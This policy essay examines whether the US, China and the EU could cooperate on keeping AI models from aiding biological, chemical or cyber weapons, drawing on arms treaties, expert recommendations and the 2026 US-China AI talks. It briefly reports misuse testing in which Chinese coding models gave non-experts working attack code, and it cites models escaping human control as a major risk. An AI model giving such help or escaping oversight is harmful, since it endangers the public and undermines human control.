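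Researchers comparing American and Chinese AI texts have found overlap, though little of it concerns weapons. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap on subjects such as system reliability, algorithmic transparency and the involvement of many kinds of stakeholders. These are reasonable topics for a first meeting, but an agreement on transparency would not settle how either government should handle a model that is good at virology.

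In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, reported that Chinese and foreign AI safety benchmarks use similar methods but cover different topics. Foreign tests tend to emphasise the dangers of advanced models and malicious users, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. These findings come from a summary in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI.

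CAICT's own 58-page report does not discuss CBRN risks at all, which the newsletter called surprising because CAICT's president had previously stressed their importance. But CAICT tested 15 Chinese open-source coding models for misuse in hacking. In one type of test, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Chinese evaluators therefore already run the kind of misuse tests that weapons risks require, although weapons questions would need far stricter secrecy.

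Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 of China's Framework is mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and companies, so it should not be read as an offer to other governments. The drafters published an English translation and wrote of promoting international consensus, but they released the document at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN meetings the following week. Sheehan and Singer see it as a way for China to lead by example, without laying the groundwork for any specific agreement. The NIST draft and the EU's code are also domestic documents, so their similarities to the Framework do not amount to promises between governments.

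### Is agreement weakest where concern is greatest?

Much of the concern about AI and weapons involves biology. The Bletchley signatories mentioned biotechnology but not chemistry or nuclear physics. According to Brookings' *From Geneva*, American and Chinese participants in unofficial talks share concerns about cyber risks and AI-enabled biological risks. Yet the BWC has no inspectorate, and the United States, the EU and China have no common list of controlled pathogens. This suggests that the treaties offer the least common ground on biology, where people worry most about AI.

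The comparison with chemical weapons supports this view. The OPCW's scientific advisers had already reported on AI while BWC members were still negotiating over whether to create a similar advisory body. China's arms control white paper also connects AI with chemical weapons but not biological ones. Concordia AI suggests that the government may have wanted to publicise the workshop it had hosted with the OPCW. If so, China wrote about AI and chemicals partly because it had worked with a shared institution on an event it could publicise.

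Xiao Xi, a dean at China's Jilin University, points to the same weakness in an essay that *AI Safety in China* also summarises. She argues that AI lowers the barriers to bioterrorism while the BWC still lacks binding verification and AI has no specialised binding treaty. She recommends cooperation through the UN. Khotcholava (2026), at the UN's disarmament research institute, argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks.

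The United States, the EU and China have more common ground in biological weapons law than a pessimistic reading suggests. All three accept the Biological Weapons Convention's definition of a biological weapon, and their pathogen lists overlap considerably. The convention's lack of inspectors also matters less for AI misuse than a comparison with chemical weapons law suggests, because the OPCW's chemical weapons inspectors have no right to visit a software company either. For AI misuse, the convention's main disadvantage is that it has no permanent body where scientists from all three can study what AI models can do.

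Hacking is an even harder case because no weapons treaty covers it. It was the main concern behind the US government's order on advanced AI in June 2026 and its restrictions on Anthropic's models. Governments that want common rules on AI-assisted cyberattacks will have to find them outside nonproliferation law.

### An expert attempt to combine the two

INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) contains the 20 proposals that the INHR and CNAS working group on AI and biology published in December. Fourteen organisations endorsed the text, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and St Petersburg State University.

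The experts cover both general-purpose and specialised biological models, whereas the EU's AI Act may leave out some protein models. They consider only harms that could have a global impact. Governments should routinely require safety evaluations for these harms and decide in advance what happens when a model has a dangerous capability. They should also build their own capacity to test models, without running laboratory experiments that might create what the tests are meant to prevent.

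The experts ask governments only to consider when it might be appropriate to restrict open-weight models, for example if developers have trained a model on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Even this is notable in a text with several Chinese endorsers, because Chinese companies publish so many of their models. The experts also want governments to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, including for the desktop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

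The last four proposals are international. Governments would reaffirm the norm against biological weapons and consider a way to give BWC members scientific advice about AI. They would also explore international agreements, name a national contact point for AI and biological risks, and share information about threats. The experts use the treaty for the prohibition and for scientific advice, and leave the rules for developers to each government. This division is sensible because governments could start testing models without waiting for BWC members to reach consensus.

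The American, European and Chinese texts already contain much material for a joint document, as the wording shows. The experts describe the danger with the same four verbs as Biden's executive order, adapt their definition of a general-purpose model from the EU's AI Act, and cite the Tianjin guidelines as a precedent for codes of conduct.

The endorsements are weaker evidence of what governments would accept. The experts note that the text does not necessarily reflect the views of everyone involved. CNAS helped draft the text but does not endorse documents as an institution. The only endorser based in the EU was Alethia, a Polish organisation. An undated version of the INHR text adds Pour Demain, which works in Belgium and Switzerland, and AI Safety Asia, but omits St Petersburg State University.

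In November 2025, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, published a report by another group of around 40 Chinese and foreign experts, who put more emphasis on the UN. According to AI Safety in China, they called for joint restrictions on AI in sensitive CBRN and missile-related fields, shared testing platforms and emergency procedures that could halt a model's deployment. By naming both CBRN and missiles, they covered the categories in both Western and Chinese AI documents. However, the conference's official summaries of its main sessions barely mentioned AI.

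### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held a formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and did not meet on the subject again for more than two years. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* urged the administration to seek common ground on keeping AI models from helping anyone acquire chemical or biological weapons. The article recommended working towards a shared understanding of the risks before negotiating specific commitments.

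At that summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between governments, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). But AI Safety in China noted that the official Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope.

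Bessent's aim closely resembles that of Resolution 1540, which already obliges China and the United States to keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from non-state actors. The resolution could have given the protocol a legal basis that both countries accept. Relying on it would also have narrowed the protocol's subject, because a powerful model can help criminals in many ways unrelated to these weapons.

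By September the agenda had moved towards hacking. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reported that Washington had also suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information. China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) that the first round took place that month as part of trade consultations. Trade officials can arrange a meeting quickly, but they do not implement the Biological Weapons Convention.

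President Xi visited Washington later in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced an agreement to hold another round in November and to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) explains that the Chinese statement included jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI", while the American one concentrated on the dialogue and the incident channel.

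According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the November dialogue to cover sharing testing methods and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, an account that belongs to China's state broadcaster, listed three priorities: a common way to grade AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a voice for more countries. It treats a shared definition of "major risk" as a precondition for the rest. Its examples of major risk are models that escape human control, not models that help with weapons.

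The treaties could supply part of that definition. The two governments could agree that a major risk includes any model that gives substantial help with a weapon banned by the BWC or the CWC, and that a developer's discovery of such a model is an incident worth reporting. They would still have to decide how much help is substantial, but they would not need to negotiate what a chemical or biological weapon is.

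An incident channel is useful only once something has gone wrong. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri therefore proposes that the American and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The lack of such pre-release duties is also the main gap in the weapons treaties. Abiri sees an obstacle to this discussion in an American idea that has become government policy. The administration's June order rules out mandatory licences for new models, which shows how difficult the discussion might be.

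When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the discussion of weapons was mainly about military AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is more general (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). It says Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions, biological weapons or chemical weapons.

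### Is an agreement realistic?

In August 2026, Lewis dismissed calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons. In his view, major powers reach such agreements only when they share a fear, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and all want to act on it. He saw little sign of this in China or Russia. He also thinks that every additional participant makes agreement harder, so the UN is the wrong place to start, and he would not let company leaders take part as equals of governments.

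China partly answered Lewis's doubts about it by agreeing to the dialogue and the incident channel within a month of his article. But neither is an agreement on biological weapons. Lonergan points out that they have no means of enforcement or verification and do not amount to arms control. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals less likely to misread each other. Lewis's conditions seem right for a new binding treaty, but they are too strict for measures like these.

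The BWC could still be a basis for the small-group talks Lewis prefers. Its members have already agreed on the ban, so two or three governments could discuss how to apply it to AI models without asking the others to renegotiate anything. But a deal between the United States and China would leave out the EU, which has the most developed binding rules for AI companies. Lewis expects Europe to want a place in any talks.

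Lewis also doubts that AI changes the threat very much. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not remove those problems. This is a fair warning against treating a model's laboratory advice as a finished weapon. But he overstates the case when he writes that nobody has used such weapons except in attacks on a salad bar and a subway car. Japan used them against Chinese cities in the Second World War, and somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. China and the United States therefore have their own reasons to fear biological attacks, which might make a shared sense of threat easier to build than he suggests.

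NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published during the September visit, argues that the risk may come more from what governments believe AI can do than from what it can actually do, and urges the two presidents to start addressing AI and biological weapons. A government that believed AI had given its rival a new kind of weapon, for instance, might expand its own secret research. Sharing testing methods in the new dialogue could reduce that danger.

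Lewis suspects that China might use AI negotiations to slow the United States down. He recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. Both countries could be tempted to propose AI rules that mainly burden the other. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would affect Chinese developers most, while a limit on the computing power used for training would probably restrict American companies more. A rule against AI help with banned weapons would be more neutral, because it would apply to any model capable of giving such help, however its developer trained or released it.

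Opinion in Washington is also divided. Semafor found that even supporters of the dialogue are wary of trusting China, that some sceptics think the talks could backfire, and that the argument does not follow party lines. Lewis still thinks governments should start from existing treaties such as the BWC and ask what they need to add, which is a narrower task than writing a new agreement. He insists that nothing will happen without the support of national leaders. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they must also settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
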